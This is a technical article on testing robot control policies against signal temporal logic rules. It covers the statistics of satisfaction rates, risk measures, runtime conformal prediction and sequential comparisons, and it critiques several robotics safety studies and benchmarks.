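Averaging over runs discards information even with a good formula. If the robot is too close for a single 6-second stretch in each of ten one-minute runs, the pooled share of time is 10%. It is also 10% if nine runs are clean and the robot is too close for the whole of the tenth. Sakano and colleagues' summary scores have similar problems. For each rule they report the sum of the robustness scores over all runs, the lowest score, and the average score of the runs that violated the rule. Suppose one policy scores 0.2 m in 99 runs and −0.5 m, a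 collision, in the last. Its sum is 19.3, which is higher than the sum of 19 for a policy that scores 0.19 m in all 100 runs and never breaks the rule. The lowest score does reveal the collision.

The average robustness over violating runs can get worse when the policy improves. With nine violations of −0.1 m and one of −0.5 m, the average is −0.14 m. If the designer fixes the nine mild violations, the average drops to −0.5 m because only the severe one is left. A regulator should read the average alongside the number of violations.

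The remaining case for STL is that it gives testers one language for criteria that would otherwise each need a separate program. A script for the longest excursion takes a few lines. It takes more if the rule also requires a second of safety after each recovery, sets a floor that the clearance may never cross, and applies only after the robot has left its dock, and a reader then has to study the code to find out what it measures. In STL, testers join the parts with "and" and "until", and any standard monitor can evaluate the result. Kress-Gazit and colleagues give the example of a robot whose right arm must stay on its side of the table unless the left arm drops the spatula, in which case it must pick the spatula up within 10 seconds.

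The formulas can also take existing statistics as input. Westhofen and colleagues mention that an STL formula can use a criticality metric as one of its signals, so an engineer could write

$$\mathcal{G}\,\big(\text{TTC} < 2 \rightarrow \mathcal{F}_{[0,1]}\,(\text{TTC} \ge 2)\big)$$

to require that every dangerous approach ends within a second. This distinguishes one long approach from several short ones, which TET on its own does not. The formula would still pass run B, where the robot stands still, so the engineer would need to add the recovery rule for clearance, and would still need the share of time in violation to catch run D.

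## Estimating how often a robot satisfies a formula

A satisfaction rate such as 97% describes all the runs a robot could make under certain conditions, but a tester sees only a sample of them. The tester checks each sampled run against the formula to determine whether it counts as a failure, then uses statistics to estimate the failure rate across all runs under those conditions and how far off that estimate may be.

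### What 97 runs out of 100 establish

Let p be the probability that a run satisfies the formula. If 97 of 100 runs satisfied it, the best single guess for p is 0.97, but a robot with p = 0.95 would do at least that well about one time in four. The exact confidence interval, which goes back to Clopper and Pearson in 1934, covers every value of p that is reasonably compatible with the count. At its lower end, $p_L$, a result of 97 or better has a probability of only 2.5%:

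$$\sum_{k=97}^{100}\binom{100}{k}\,p_L^{\,k}\,(1-p_L)^{100-k} = 0.025$$

At the upper end, a result of 97 or worse has a probability of 2.5%. Solving both equations gives an interval from 91.5% to 99.4%, so the true violation rate could be between 0.6% and 8.5%. Intervals computed this way contain the true p at least 95% of the time.

Small samples often can't settle a comparison between two policies. In the stove test by Mensah and Kress-Gazit, one policy broke the force rule with recovery time in 15 of 49 runs and the other in 12 of 50. The intervals for these rates are 18% to 45% and 13% to 38%, so the counts alone don't show which policy breaks the rule more often. Both policies started from the same 50 initial conditions, so comparing them run by run might be more precise.

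### A clean record

A robot that breaks a rule in 3% of its runs still has a probability of 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 4.8%, of getting through 100 runs without a violation. So a tester who sees no violation in 100 runs can't exclude a violation rate of about 3%. In general, the highest rate q that N clean runs leave open at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-q)^N = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

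| Runs without a violation | Highest violation rate still open |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Vacuous satisfaction makes this worse. If the robot came within 0.5 m of something in only 10 of the 100 runs, and recovered in time in all 10, its failure rate in such runs could still be 26%.

A single violation also raises the number of runs needed to demonstrate a rate below 0.1% from about 3,000 to about 4,740. A regulator with six rules needs a stricter standard for each if she wants 95% confidence in all six bounds together. Dividing the 5% error allowance by six raises the bound for 100 clean runs from 3% to 4.7% per rule.

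### Hundreds of millions of miles

Kalra and Paddock (2016) give the classic example in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report on whether test driving can demonstrate the reliability of self-driving cars. Roughly one person dies on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. By the 3/N rule, a self-driving fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that it is no more deadly than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need almost 14 years to cover that distance. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, or nearly 10 billion miles if its death rate matched that of human drivers.

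Kalra and Paddock estimate that the required test driving is hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, which would take existing fleets tens and sometimes hundreds of years. They conclude that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries. Paddock, quoted in Automotive Fleet's *new testing methods urged for self driving cars*, said that even 10 million miles would not support statistical conclusions. A car ten times as deadly as a human driver would have a 37% chance of driving that far without killing anyone.

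Violations of a clearance or recovery rule are much more common than deaths, so a few hundred runs can give a useful estimate of their rate. Estimating how many of these violations lead to an injury requires separate evidence.

A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* objects that Kalra and Paddock ignore everything about a car except its miles. Since nobody would build one without abundant precautions, the contributor argues, the better question is how much driving adds to the confidence people already had. The answer depends heavily on that earlier confidence. Suppose a robot breaks a rule in either 0.1% or 1% of its runs, and it completes 100 runs without breaking it. A regulator who thought the two rates equally likely should now be 71% sure of the lower one. Starting at 90% would bring her to 96%, and starting at 10% would bring her to only 22%. The contributor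 accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove.

### The conditions behind the number

All these figures hold only for the conditions from which the runs were drawn. Snyder and colleagues state the usual assumption that the conditions of each trial are independent draws from one distribution. A confidence interval accounts for chance variation in those draws, but not for drawing from the wrong distribution.

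For example, suppose a warehouse robot breaks the recovery rule in 1% of runs in quiet aisles and 20% of runs in busy ones. A test with nine quiet runs for every busy one would give a violation rate of about 2.9%. If the customer's aisles are busy half the time, the rate there is 10.5%. A larger test with the same mixture would still give about 2.9%, with a narrower confidence interval. Reporting separate rates for quiet and busy aisles solves this, provided that the robot behaves the same way in the customer's busy aisles.

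The runs must also be independent. Ten runs from each of ten starting positions are good evidence about those ten positions but much weaker evidence about the rest of the floor. After the policy is retrained, earlier runs describe only the old version.

### Statistical model checking

Long before robot researchers began combining formulas with sampling, computer scientists called this approach statistical model checking, because it samples a system's behaviours instead of searching them all. *Smoothed Model Checking for Uncertain Continuous Time Markov Chains* (2014) describes the procedure for MITL formulas, and the same procedure can be applied to a robot.

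1. The tester writes a formula with bounded time windows.
2. She draws a starting state and disturbances at random, and runs the robot or a simulator for at least the formula's horizon.
3. A monitor checks the formula on the recording and returns 1 or 0.
4. She repeats this N times and treats the results as tosses of a coin that shows 1 with an unknown probability p.
5. She estimates p, or tests whether p is at least some required value θ.

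For the estimate, *Formal Verification of Probabilistic SystemC Models with Statistical Model Checking* (2017) gives the number of runs that guarantees an error of at most δ with confidence 1 − α:

$$N = \left\lceil \frac{1}{2\delta^2}\,\ln\frac{2}{\alpha} \right\rceil$$

Estimating the satisfaction rate p to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence takes 738 runs, and estimating it to within 1 point takes 18,445. The number of runs doesn't depend on the length of the formula or the complexity of the robot, so the method works on systems too large for an exhaustive search. The equation for the number of runs overestimates the error when p is close to 1. If 97% of 738 runs satisfy the formula, the exact interval extends only a little over 1 point either way.

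Testing whether a robot meets a threshold can take far fewer runs than estimating how often it satisfies the formula. In Abraham Wald's sequential test, the tester chooses a value on either side of the threshold, say 97% and 93% for a required 95%. After each run, she compares how likely the results so far would be under each value, and she stops when one value makes them at least 19 times as likely as the other does. About 70 clean runs are enough to accept the robot, and each violation raises the number of clean runs needed by about 20. Four violations in the first 14 runs are enough to reject it.

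The gap between 93% and 97% is called the indifference region, because a robot whose true rate lies inside it may pass or fail. The tester has to choose this gap before knowing anything about p. Wang, Zarei and Bonakdarpour (2019), in *Statistical Verification of Hyperproperties for Cyber-Physical Systems*, remove the need for it by computing the significance level directly from the runs. Their extension of STL also covers requirements that relate several runs, such as "two runs that start close together must end close together", which cannot be checked by judging each run separately.

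### How bad the worst runs are

A failure probability gives a near miss and a collision the same weight. Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications*, therefore keep each run's robustness score ρ, the signed margin by which it satisfies or violates the formula. They define the cost of a run as Z = −ρ, so that a positive cost means a violation, and summarise the costs with two measures from finance. The value-at-risk at level β is the cost that a share β of runs does not exceed:

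$$\text{VaR}_\beta(Z) = \min\{\alpha : P(Z \le \alpha) \ge \beta\}$$

The conditional value-at-risk is, roughly, the average cost of the worst 1 − β of runs:

$$\text{CVaR}_\beta(Z) = \min_{\alpha}\Big(\alpha + \frac{1}{1-\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(Z-\alpha,\,0)\big]\Big)$$

For example, a slow and a fast policy might each have 100 runs under the requirement "always stay at least 0.5 m from obstacles". A run's robustness score is its smallest margin above 0.5 m. Both policies score 0.3 m in 90 runs and 0.05 m in seven. In the other three runs, the slow policy gets as close as 0.48 m to an obstacle and the fast one hits it.

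| | Slow policy | Fast policy |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that satisfy the rule | 97% | 97% |
| Value-at-risk, 95% | −0.05 m | −0.05 m |
| Value-at-risk, 98% | 0.02 m | 0.5 m |
| Conditional value-at-risk, 95% | −0.008 m | 0.28 m |

The 95% value-at-risk means that at least 95% of runs keep a margin of 5 cm or more, which the satisfaction rate doesn't show. But the value-at-risk ignores how bad the remaining runs are, so it misses the collisions. The conditional value-at-risk averages the margin over the worst five runs and clearly distinguishes the policies.

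Risk measures can also separate plans that have the same score. Lindemann and colleagues compared six paths for a delivery robot that must visit two places while avoiding two obstacles. If the obstacles' positions are known exactly, four of the paths score 0.25. They then made the positions uncertain and drew 15,000 samples. One of the four paths still kept a margin of 0.249 in at least 97.5% of cases. For another, the guaranteed margin fell to 0.086, and for a third, the bound allowed a violation of 0.086.

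The paper's larger experiment used CARLA, a driving simulator. Each neural network controller steered a car through a double left turn 1,000 times, and the car had to stay within 2.25 m of the planned path. One controller imitated an expert program. Another used a learned control barrier function, which is meant to keep the car within a set of safe states. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the paper's bounds.

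| | Imitation | Barrier function |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that satisfy the rule | 97.5% | 86.3% |
| Average score | 0.43 m | 0.56 m |
| Average score of the worst 15% | 0.09 m | −0.29 m |

The controller that broke the rule more than five times as often has the better average score. Lindemann and colleagues acknowledge that the plain satisfaction rate identifies the better controller here, but say that it doesn't always. The choice of formula matters just as much. When they applied the rule only after the first ten seconds, the barrier controller satisfied it in all 1,000 runs and the imitation controller in 97.5%. So all the barrier controller's violations came while it was correcting the car's random starting position.

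Estimates of the tail need a lot of data. For the imitation controller, the 99% upper bound on the conditional value-at-risk is 1.44 m. The researchers had capped violations at 1.25 m, so the bound is uninformative, and they dropped the measure from the rest of the comparison. Their bound on the value-at-risk is tighter, but at the 95% level and with 99% confidence, the printed formula gives a finite value only with at least 1,060 runs. The paper lists such values for 1,000 runs, so the calculation must have differed slightly from the formula.

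These risk measures ignore how long a violation lasts because the robustness score does. A tester who cares about duration can instead use the length of the longest continuous violation as the cost. The 95% value-at-risk is then the shortest recovery deadline that at least 95% of runs meet.

### Predicting the verdict during a run

A robot that satisfies a formula in 99% of runs may still violate it in the current one. In *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022) try to predict such violations during the run. A neural network predicts the rest of the signal from the recording so far, and a monitor computes the robustness score $\hat\rho$ of the completed signal. The prediction may be wrong, so they measure how large its error usually is.

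For this they set aside k complete runs that played no part in training the network. For each one they compute the error $R = \hat\rho - \rho$, which is positive if the prediction was too optimistic. They sort the errors and take as C the one at position

$$\lceil (k+1)(1-\delta) \rceil,$$

where δ is the error rate they are willing to accept. With 99 runs and δ = 0.05, C is the 95th smallest error. If the new run comes from the same distribution, its error is equally likely to land at any rank among all 100, so it exceeds C with a probability of at most 5%. The monitor clears a run when $\hat\rho > C$. If C is 0.15 m, a predicted margin of 0.2 m is enough and one of 0.1 m isn't.

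The method works for any predictor and any distribution, and for a finite number of runs. If the monitor clears a run that then violates the formula, the run's error must be above C, so at most 5% of all runs are both cleared and in violation. The share of violations among cleared runs can be higher. For example, if the monitor clears only 100 runs in 1,000, up to half of those could violate the formula without breaking the guarantee. The 5% is also an average over possible sets of calibration runs, so a particular set may do worse.

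The method assumes that the calibration runs and the new run are independent draws from the same distribution. This assumption fails if the warehouse is busier than it was during calibration. It also fails if the robot brakes whenever the monitor does not clear it, unless the robot reacted the same way in the calibration runs.

A simulated F-16 had to stay above 750 m for the next two seconds. With 5,680 calibration runs and δ = 0.05, the error stayed within C in 96 of 100 test runs, and no cleared run broke the rule. In CARLA, with 200 calibration runs, the error stayed within C in 95 of 100 test runs for each of two controllers, and one cleared run left the permitted lane. The researchers also set a recovery-and-hold rule, which required that whenever the car was more than 1.25 m off its path, a five-second stretch within 1.25 m begin within five seconds.

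They also describe a variant that bounds the error on every future state, which helps show what part of a formula is at risk. Because this variant divides δ by the number of predicted steps, it needs at least 3,999 calibration runs to produce a finite bound for the F-16's 200 steps, compared with 19 for the direct method.

### Choosing between two policies

Developers often want to know only whether a new policy is better than the old one. If a tester repeats an ordinary 5% test after every run and stops at the first positive result, she will declare improvements that don't exist far more than 5% of the time. The procedure by Snyder and colleagues keeps the probability of ever favouring a policy that is no better at or below 5%, even if she checks the results after every pair of runs. Their theorem instead states a bound on the probability that the new policy is no better once the test has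 favoured it, but the proof doesn't establish that bound.

They applied the procedure to recorded runs on ten robot tasks, comparing a pretrained policy with one trained from scratch for each task. The partial-credit scores counted completed subtasks, with six to eight possible outcomes per task. When runs were scored only as success or failure, they used STEP, an earlier sequential test for yes-or-no results.

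| Total runs used | Fixed number | Sequential, success or failure | Sequential, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five tasks in simulation | 2,000 | 1,280 | 598 |
| Five tasks on physical robots | 500 | 376 | 286 |

In the apple-cutting task, success rates did not separate the policies after 50 runs each, but partial credit did after 29. Neither score separated the policies in two of the ten tasks. The method also ranked four policies from RoboArena, a crowd-sourced collection of tests on physical robots, using about 1,420 of the 2,560 available runs. It needed only 18 runs of the weakest policy.

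Partial credit needs fewer runs partly because it measures something other than how often a policy finishes the task. A policy that always completes seven of eight subtasks averages 0.875 but never finishes. One that finishes in 80% of runs and freezes before completing any subtask in the rest averages 0.8, so with enough runs the test will rank it lower. Scoring a robot by the share of its STL rules that it satisfies has the same weakness, because satisfying a rule about smooth turning can offset breaking one about collisions. For a rule that matters on its own, the tester should compare how often each robot satisfies that rule, even though this takes more runs.

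## Experiments with robots and with people who read formulas

Sakano and colleagues tested their method with a kart on one track of the video game Mario Kart, and with a TurtleBot3 that had to reach a random goal among stationary obstacles in a simulated arena of 5 by 5 metres. In each case, they recorded 100 runs of a policy and checked each run against three STL rules. A designer then changed the reward, which is the number a policy learns to maximise, and trained the policy further before another 100 runs.

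| Rule | Satisfied before | Satisfied after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kart: always stay below 90 km/h | 30% | 83% | 53 |
| Kart: return to the track within 60 steps | 8% | 99% | 91 |
| Kart: in a sharp turn, don't accelerate until the turn levels out | 87% | 95% | 8 |
| TurtleBot3: end sharp turns within 50 steps and turn gently for 5 more | 9% | 36% | 27 |
| TurtleBot3: reach the goal within 800 steps | 18% | 54% | 36 |
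| TurtleBot3: get back to 0.5 m from an obstacle within 50 steps | 45% | 67% | 22 |

The average gain is 39.5 points, but the abstract gives 43.8. The difference comes from the caption for the sharp-turn rule, which lists a gain of 53 points, although the table shows a rise from 9% to 36%, or 27 points. The gain for the kart's speed limit was 53 points, so somebody probably copied that number into the wrong caption.

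The abstract also reports a 27% improvement in smooth navigation on the physical TurtleBot3. For the hardware experiment, the researchers traced the two policies' paths by hand but reported no satisfaction rates. The 27% figure matches the 27-point gain for sharp turns in simulation. The retrained robot's real path looks smoother, though Sakano and colleagues note that the robot turned more often than in simulation.

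Five of the six gains are too large to be chance. The sixth, for the acceleration rule, is uncertain because the exact 95% intervals overlap (79% to 93% before retraining and 89% to 98% after), and 100 runs are too few to show whether retraining helped. The kart's runs took place under fixed conditions and differed only because the policy chooses its actions partly at random, so the 99% result applies only to one track and one setting.

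The rule about returning to the track allows brief excursions and forbids sustained ones, so it is a good test of what the scores add to the satisfaction rate, but here they add nothing. The surface under the kart is a category with no natural distance, so a kart that spends 61 steps on the grass gets the same score as one that never comes back. Every violating run scores −19, and the averages in the table (−17.4 before retraining and 0.8 after) are consistent with a score of +1 for every satisfying run. The average score is then 20p − 19, where p is the satisfaction rate.

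The published averages imply that the 30 runs that obeyed the speed limit before retraining peaked 26 km/h below it on average. Some of these runs may have obeyed the limit only because the karts were driving badly, since 92 of the 100 karts had left the track for too long and a kart stuck on the grass easily stays under the limit.

Sakano and colleagues also give rules of thumb for turning scores into advice. To catch rare but severe failures, they say the regulator should ask for an analysis of edge cases when the worst score is far below the average score of the violating runs. This test can't detect a single violation, because that run's score is both the worst and the average. After retraining, for example, one kart in 100 failed to return to the track in time. The test would also have missed the remaining violations of the acceleration rule. Before retraining, 13 runs broke that rule,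 with an average score of −1.56. Afterwards five runs broke it, with an average of −2.13 and a worst score of −2.14, so they were about as severe as the worst violation before retraining.

### What caused the gains

The original kart reward included a term for short lap times, but the equation for the new reward leaves it out. A kart that is rewarded less for speed will break a speed limit less often. Sakano and colleagues report no lap times, so we can't tell whether the higher satisfaction rate came with slower laps.

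The TurtleBot3 policy, which the paper describes as under-trained, had trained for only 500 episodes. The new version trained for a few hundred more, with a larger penalty for being near obstacles and a new penalty for abrupt changes in turning. Nothing in the new reward concerned time, yet the share of runs that met the deadline tripled. Smoother driving may explain part of this, but so may the extra training. Training a second copy of the policy for just as long on the old reward would have separated the two effects.

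The study also doesn't test whether STL was needed. Sakano and colleagues found no directly comparable STL-based method for black-box policies, so they compared each policy with its earlier version. They could have tested their claim about aggregate metrics on their existing recordings by looking for a case where the share of time spent too close, or the longest excursion, would lead a regulator to different advice than STL would. Such a case seems unlikely for the obstacle rule, since a high share of time too close also suggests a larger penalty for being close.

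The TurtleBot3 results allow one comparison between a success rate and a formula. After retraining, the robot reached its goal in 87 of 100 runs, but only 54% of runs met the 800-step deadline. If both figures describe the same runs, the robot reached its goal late in about a third of all runs. A success rate without a deadline doesn't show this, but recording how long each run took would also have shown it.

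### Thresholds inside a success label

The rule that decides what counts as a success can also be flawed. Mensah and Kress-Gazit translated the success criteria of existing benchmarks into STL and examined the scores. Most of their cases come from LIBERO, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm.

In one task, the arm has to put a chocolate pudding into a basket. One run passed by 0.056 mm and another failed by 14.9 mm, though in both the pudding lay just inside the basket, away from the middle. A third run failed by 448.5 mm because the arm had put in a juice carton instead. Both failures count the same in the success rate.

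In another task, the arm puts two mugs on two plates, and the centre of each mug must be within 30 mm of the centre of its plate. The policy VLA-Adapter succeeded in all 50 runs and π0.5 in 45. All five of π0.5's failures missed the criterion by less than 4 mm, with both mugs standing on their plates. Counting them as successes gives both policies 50 out of 50. The robustness score was modestly useful here because the researchers could use it to identify which five videos to watch.

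This is also the task in which only 16 of 47 successes lasted a full second. Mensah and Kress-Gazit found this by repeating OpenVLA-OFT's successful runs with one extra second at the end. In one of the other 31, the gripper was still holding the mug when the benchmark recorded success, and then lifted it by 26.5 mm. Some of the 31 might still have ended well if given more time, so they are doubtful successes but not necessarily failures.

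These cases are illustrations. The LIBERO ones, including the stove test with its two force rules, come from three of the 40 tasks that Mensah and Kress-Gazit ran, so they don't show how often a success label misleads. All the cases come from simulation, where the monitor receives exact positions and forces that no physical sensor would provide.

### Why textbook formulas misfire on recordings

Huang and colleagues began with ten readable formulas for kitchen robots and ended with 20 that their software runs. Taken literally, they write, most of the ten would have given wrong verdicts, in both directions. They use linear temporal logic over finite traces, a relative of STL for numbered steps and true-or-false signals. Its operators have no time windows, so any duration has to enter through a counter inside a predicate. Their example is a rule for holding things:

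$$\mathcal{G}\,\big(\text{grasped} \rightarrow (\text{stable}\;\mathcal{U}\;\text{released})\big)$$

Once the robot has grasped an object, the grasp must stay stable until the robot releases it. A run that ends while the robot is still holding a cup correctly breaks this rule, because the release never comes. A cup that slips out of the closing gripper and lands on the counter satisfies it, because the signals look like a release. The contact signal also flickers, so a single frame without contact can pass for a release while the cup never moves. (A frame is one control step, or 0.05 seconds.)

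Huang and colleagues repaired the first fault by adding the alternative "or the grasp stays stable to the end of the recording". For the slipping cup they wrote a separate formula:

$$\mathcal{G}\,\big(\text{grasp ends} \rightarrow (\text{released} \vee (\neg\text{left gripper}\;\mathcal{U}\;\text{grasped}))\big)$$

Whenever a grasp ends, either the robot must have meant to let go or the object must stay within the gripper until the robot has hold of it again. The software infers that the robot meant to let go if the gripper was opening or the object already had support. The second condition, which uses the "until" operator, keeps a flicker in the grasp signal from counting as a violation.

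They also gave every "eventually" a deadline of five seconds. Without one, the rule that a released object must eventually come to rest can fail only at the last frame, when no time remains to observe a recovery. They acknowledge that five seconds is a compromise. Of the objects that took unusually long to settle, 22% had not settled when the recording stopped, so a longer deadline would only have delayed the same verdict for them.

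### How a monitor starts again

The software translates each formula into a machine with a few states that reads the recording frame by frame. For the grasp rule, the machine is either idle, waiting for a release, or in a violated state. An ordinary monitor never leaves the violated state, so it can't tell whether the robot regained its grip after a tenth of a second or dragged a slipping pan across the kitchen. Huang and colleagues add a recovery formula that opens a way out. In simplified notation, the one for grasping is

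$$\mathcal{G}\,\big((\text{grasped} \wedge \neg\text{stable}) \rightarrow \mathcal{F}\,(\text{stable} \vee \neg\text{grasped})\big).$$

As soon as the object moves with the gripper again, or the robot no longer holds it, the software logs how long the violation lasted and returns the machine to its idle state. One recording can therefore contain several violations, each with its own start and end.

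However, "recovery" means different things for different rules. If a drawer hits an obstacle while the robot is opening it, the robot must start to back off within five seconds, and a violation occurs if that time runs out first. The matching recovery formula is true once the robot backs off or the five seconds end, so it is already true at the moment of the violation, and the monitor restarts at once. Even if the robot keeps pushing for another half minute, the monitor records a violation of almost no duration. The rule against spilling during a transfer has the same structure. Huang and colleagues report that most violations were nearly instantaneous, but for these two rules the formulas practically guarantee that result.

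Their durations are still informative where the recovery formula describes a physical change. For example, OpenVLA had the most collisions per opportunity and also the longest collisions, which lasted almost 2% of the run for each triggering event.

### Where brief ends and sustained begins

Huang and colleagues used their data to decide how long a violation could last and still be tolerated. In the flickering stability signal, false readings lasted one or two frames and real ones seven or more, so they set the filter at five. The durations of forbidden contacts, such as an elbow against a cupboard, showed no such gap and tailed off smoothly. They chose to tolerate contacts of up to 20 frames, or one second, because 90% of the contacts they had measured were no longer than that.

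A human audit gives some support for the one-second tolerance. The monitor agreed with every verdict in the audit at tolerances of up to 20 frames (one second), but agreement fell to 75% at 40 frames, presumably because the longer tolerance excused contacts that people had confirmed as violations. This is some evidence against a two-second limit, but no evidence that contacts become distinctly more dangerous after one second.

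The contact rule also has no force threshold, so a hard half-second blow doesn't count as a violation. *SafeVLA-Bench*, by contrast, limits contact force to 200 newtons and counts a single frame above the limit, on the same two families of simulated tasks, LIBERO and the kitchens of RoboCasa365. Its eight kinds of rule are plain "always" requirements without recovery windows, but its researchers used 22,500 runs to reconstruct how long violations lasted. For each rule, the table gives the share of runs that broke it, among those where it applied, and the median length of the longest violation in the runs that broke it.

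| Rule | LIBERO: runs in violation | LIBERO: longest excursion | RoboCasa365: runs in violation | RoboCasa365: longest excursion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact force at most 200 N | 12.2% | 0.05 s | 40.3% | 0.2 s |
| Other objects moved at most 5 mm | 9.7% | 2.1 s | 4.7% | 2.4 s |
| Held object tilted at most 15° | 13.4% | 1.2 s | 46.9% | 2.9 s |
| Arm doesn't touch itself | 1.9% | 1.0 s | 3.6% | 0.4 s |

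Most force violations are much shorter than a second. Huang and colleagues' monitor would not flag them unless the contact lasted longer than the force peak. *SafeVLA-Bench* would not flag a gentle contact that lasted a minute if it stayed below 200 newtons and pushed nothing aside. An engineer who wants one rule to catch both brief force peaks and long, gentle contacts has to write a recovery formula with a cap on force.

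Duration also means something different in each row. A tilted cup can spill for as long as it is tilted, so three seconds may well be worse than one. A salt shaker that the arm has pushed 6 mm aside stays there until somebody moves it back, so the violation lasts for seconds even though the push took an instant and nothing gets worse afterward. A recovery rule for displaced objects would therefore fail nearly every run in which the arm pushed something and didn't put it back, regardless of the force.

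To see how much the one-frame peaks matter, the researchers rescored the runs, counting force as a violation only if it stayed above 200 newtons for at least two frames in a row. This removed 64% of the force violations on LIBERO and 30% on RoboCasa365. It also changed the top policy in 8 of the 15 rankings, which cover three safety measures for each of five task groups. The force peaks are uncertain because the simulator computes contact once per physics step and smooths short impacts.

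The force limit matters at least as much as the duration. Averaged over all policies on RoboCasa365, 26% of runs satisfied every applicable rule with a limit of 100 newtons, 49% with 200 newtons, and 77% with 500 newtons. The 200-newton limit is a stand-in that the researchers derived from a safety standard for robots near people, and the simulations contain no people.

### Success and safety on the same runs

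Most of the policies in these tests are vision-language-action models, neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and produce robot movements. *SafeVLA-Bench* reports both the success rate and the safety rate of 24 policies. The safety rate is the share of runs that satisfy every applicable rule. On LIBERO, 15 policies succeeded in more than 90% of runs, but 18% to 28% of their runs broke at least one rule. On RoboCasa365, 38% to 56% of successful runs broke at least one rule.

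The success rate is some guide to safety. Over 18,000 runs, 58% of the failures broke a rule, compared with 22% of the successes. Huang and colleagues found 1.7 to 7 times as many violations per triggering event in failed runs as in successful ones. But the link is weak when the tasks are hard. On RoboCasa365, success rates ranged from 32% to 82%, while safety rates ranged only from 41% to 53%. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had the highest success rate and ranked sixth of nine on safety, but that ranking means little because the six safest policies were within 3 points of each other, about the margin of error for 900 runs. The firmer finding is that a large difference in success came with almost no difference in safety.

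A low safety rate can also result from the rules themselves. In one RoboCasa365 task, moving an item from a drawer to a counter, every successful run of every policy broke a rule. Either the task is impossible without a hard contact or the limit is too strict for it. The researchers leave it to whoever writes the specification to decide which.

*SafeVLA-Bench* also includes a better-designed retraining experiment than the one with the kart and the TurtleBot3. The researchers recorded 1,600 runs of π0.5 on ten LIBERO tasks and formed 607 pairs of runs with the same starting position, both successful but only one safe. They then trained the policy to prefer the safe run, which success labels could not have taught it because both runs succeeded. The safety rate rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, averaged over three training repetitions, and the success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. All versions faced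 the same 200 test runs, from starting positions not used in training. Because the rules were plain limits, the experiment shows the value of safety labels in general, but not that a formula with a recovery window would teach the policy more than a threshold.

In a small test on a physical arm, the SO-101, 4 of the 26 successful runs were unsafe. People labelled these runs from video, and the test covered two of the eight kinds of rule.

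Fewer studies of mobile robots report both kinds of measure. In *Logic-VLA*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to fly a simulated quadcopter according to a written instruction and an STL formula, both supplied by the user. The model satisfied the formulas 24.8 to 40.7 percentage points more often than a version that ignores them, depending on the test, while its success rate on the written task was at most 1.8 points lower. Judged by success rate alone, the two versions would have looked about equal. The test included formulas that the model had not seen in training, so a regulator could in principle change a rule without having the policy retrained.

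### People who check formulas

All these results assume that the formula expresses what its author meant. Sakano and colleagues translated their rules by hand, and one translation looks wrong. The kart must not accelerate in a sharp turn until the turn has levelled out, which they write as

$$\mathcal{G}\,\big(\dot\psi > 1 \rightarrow (\neg A\;\mathcal{U}\;\dot\psi < 0.04)\big),$$

where A stands for accelerating and $\dot\psi$ is the rate at which the heading changes. That rate is positive in one direction and negative in the other. A sharp turn in the negative direction never exceeds 1, so the rule doesn't apply to it. A kart that swings from a sharp positive turn straight into a sharp negative one drops below 0.04 on the way and may accelerate. Unless their software records only the size of the turning rate, the formula misses about half of what the sentence forbids, and the satisfaction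 rates of 87% and 95% are too high. Absolute value signs would repair it, and the TurtleBot3 rule has them.

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic (for System Validation)*, tested how well people notice such mistakes. They showed 62 people, with and without a background in formal methods, sets of STL constraints for an agent in a capture-the-flag game on a grid, and asked whether the constraints would keep the agent safe and let it complete its task. The participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points, which is about as accurate as guessing on a yes-or-no question.

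Participants tended to accept specifications as valid, so they were more accurate on valid specifications than on invalid ones. For a regulator, accepting an invalid specification is worse than rejecting a valid one, because she would approve a rule that lets unsafe runs pass. Participants were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, and those who knew formal methods were especially prone to overconfidence. Siu, Leahy and Mann conclude that their data don't support the common belief that people can easily interpret formal specifications.

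In a follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve people's judgement with active learning, a standard teaching method. Average accuracy was 65%, and active learning made no significant difference. Both experiments used a game on a grid, and a single clearance rule with one recovery window is probably easier to judge than a set of interacting constraints. Still, these results weaken the case for STL in certification, which rests partly on regulators being able to read the rules.

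Judging single recordings seems easier than judging formulas. Huang and colleagues ran their monitor on recordings of people steering the robots, where violations should be rare. It reported a violation in 0.73% of the checks on RoboCasa365, compared with 6.6% for the learned policies. A reviewer then examined all 81 reported violations, with the video beside a timeline of every predicate, and confirmed each one. The reviewer also confirmed 19 cases in which the monitor had reported no violation. This is good evidence that the monitor rarely raises a false alarm, but 19 cases are weak evidence that it misses nothing. The timeline also displayed the monitor's verdict, so a tendency to agree, like the one in the capture-the-flag experiment, could have raised the number of confirmations.

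A regulator could use recordings in the same way to check a translation. She would label a few runs, such as runs A to E, acceptable or unacceptable, then check whether the formula gives the same results. A recording of a kart swinging from left to right while accelerating would have exposed the missing absolute value signs.

### Software that writes formulas

Sakano and colleagues hope that language models will standardise the translation of rules in future, and others have begun to build such systems. *STeP* (2026) describes one that derives specifications from a written instruction. It uses the spatial requirements directly to plan movement and monitors the temporal and logical ones as the robot acts. On LIBERO tasks with added constraints, it completed the task and respected every constraint in 80% of runs, compared with 14% for SmolVLA and 20% for VLM-MPC-Cost. On a physical UR3e arm,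 it also did better in all four categories of constraint, most clearly with fragile objects.

The combined figure depends on both completing the task and obeying the constraints. SmolVLA's violation rate was 53%. If that is the share of runs with a violation, about a third of its runs broke no constraint and still failed the task, so its combined figure of 14% is partly due to poor task skill. A monitor that enforces the system's own translation of a rule also can't detect a mistranslation, because the robot would correctly follow the wrong rule.

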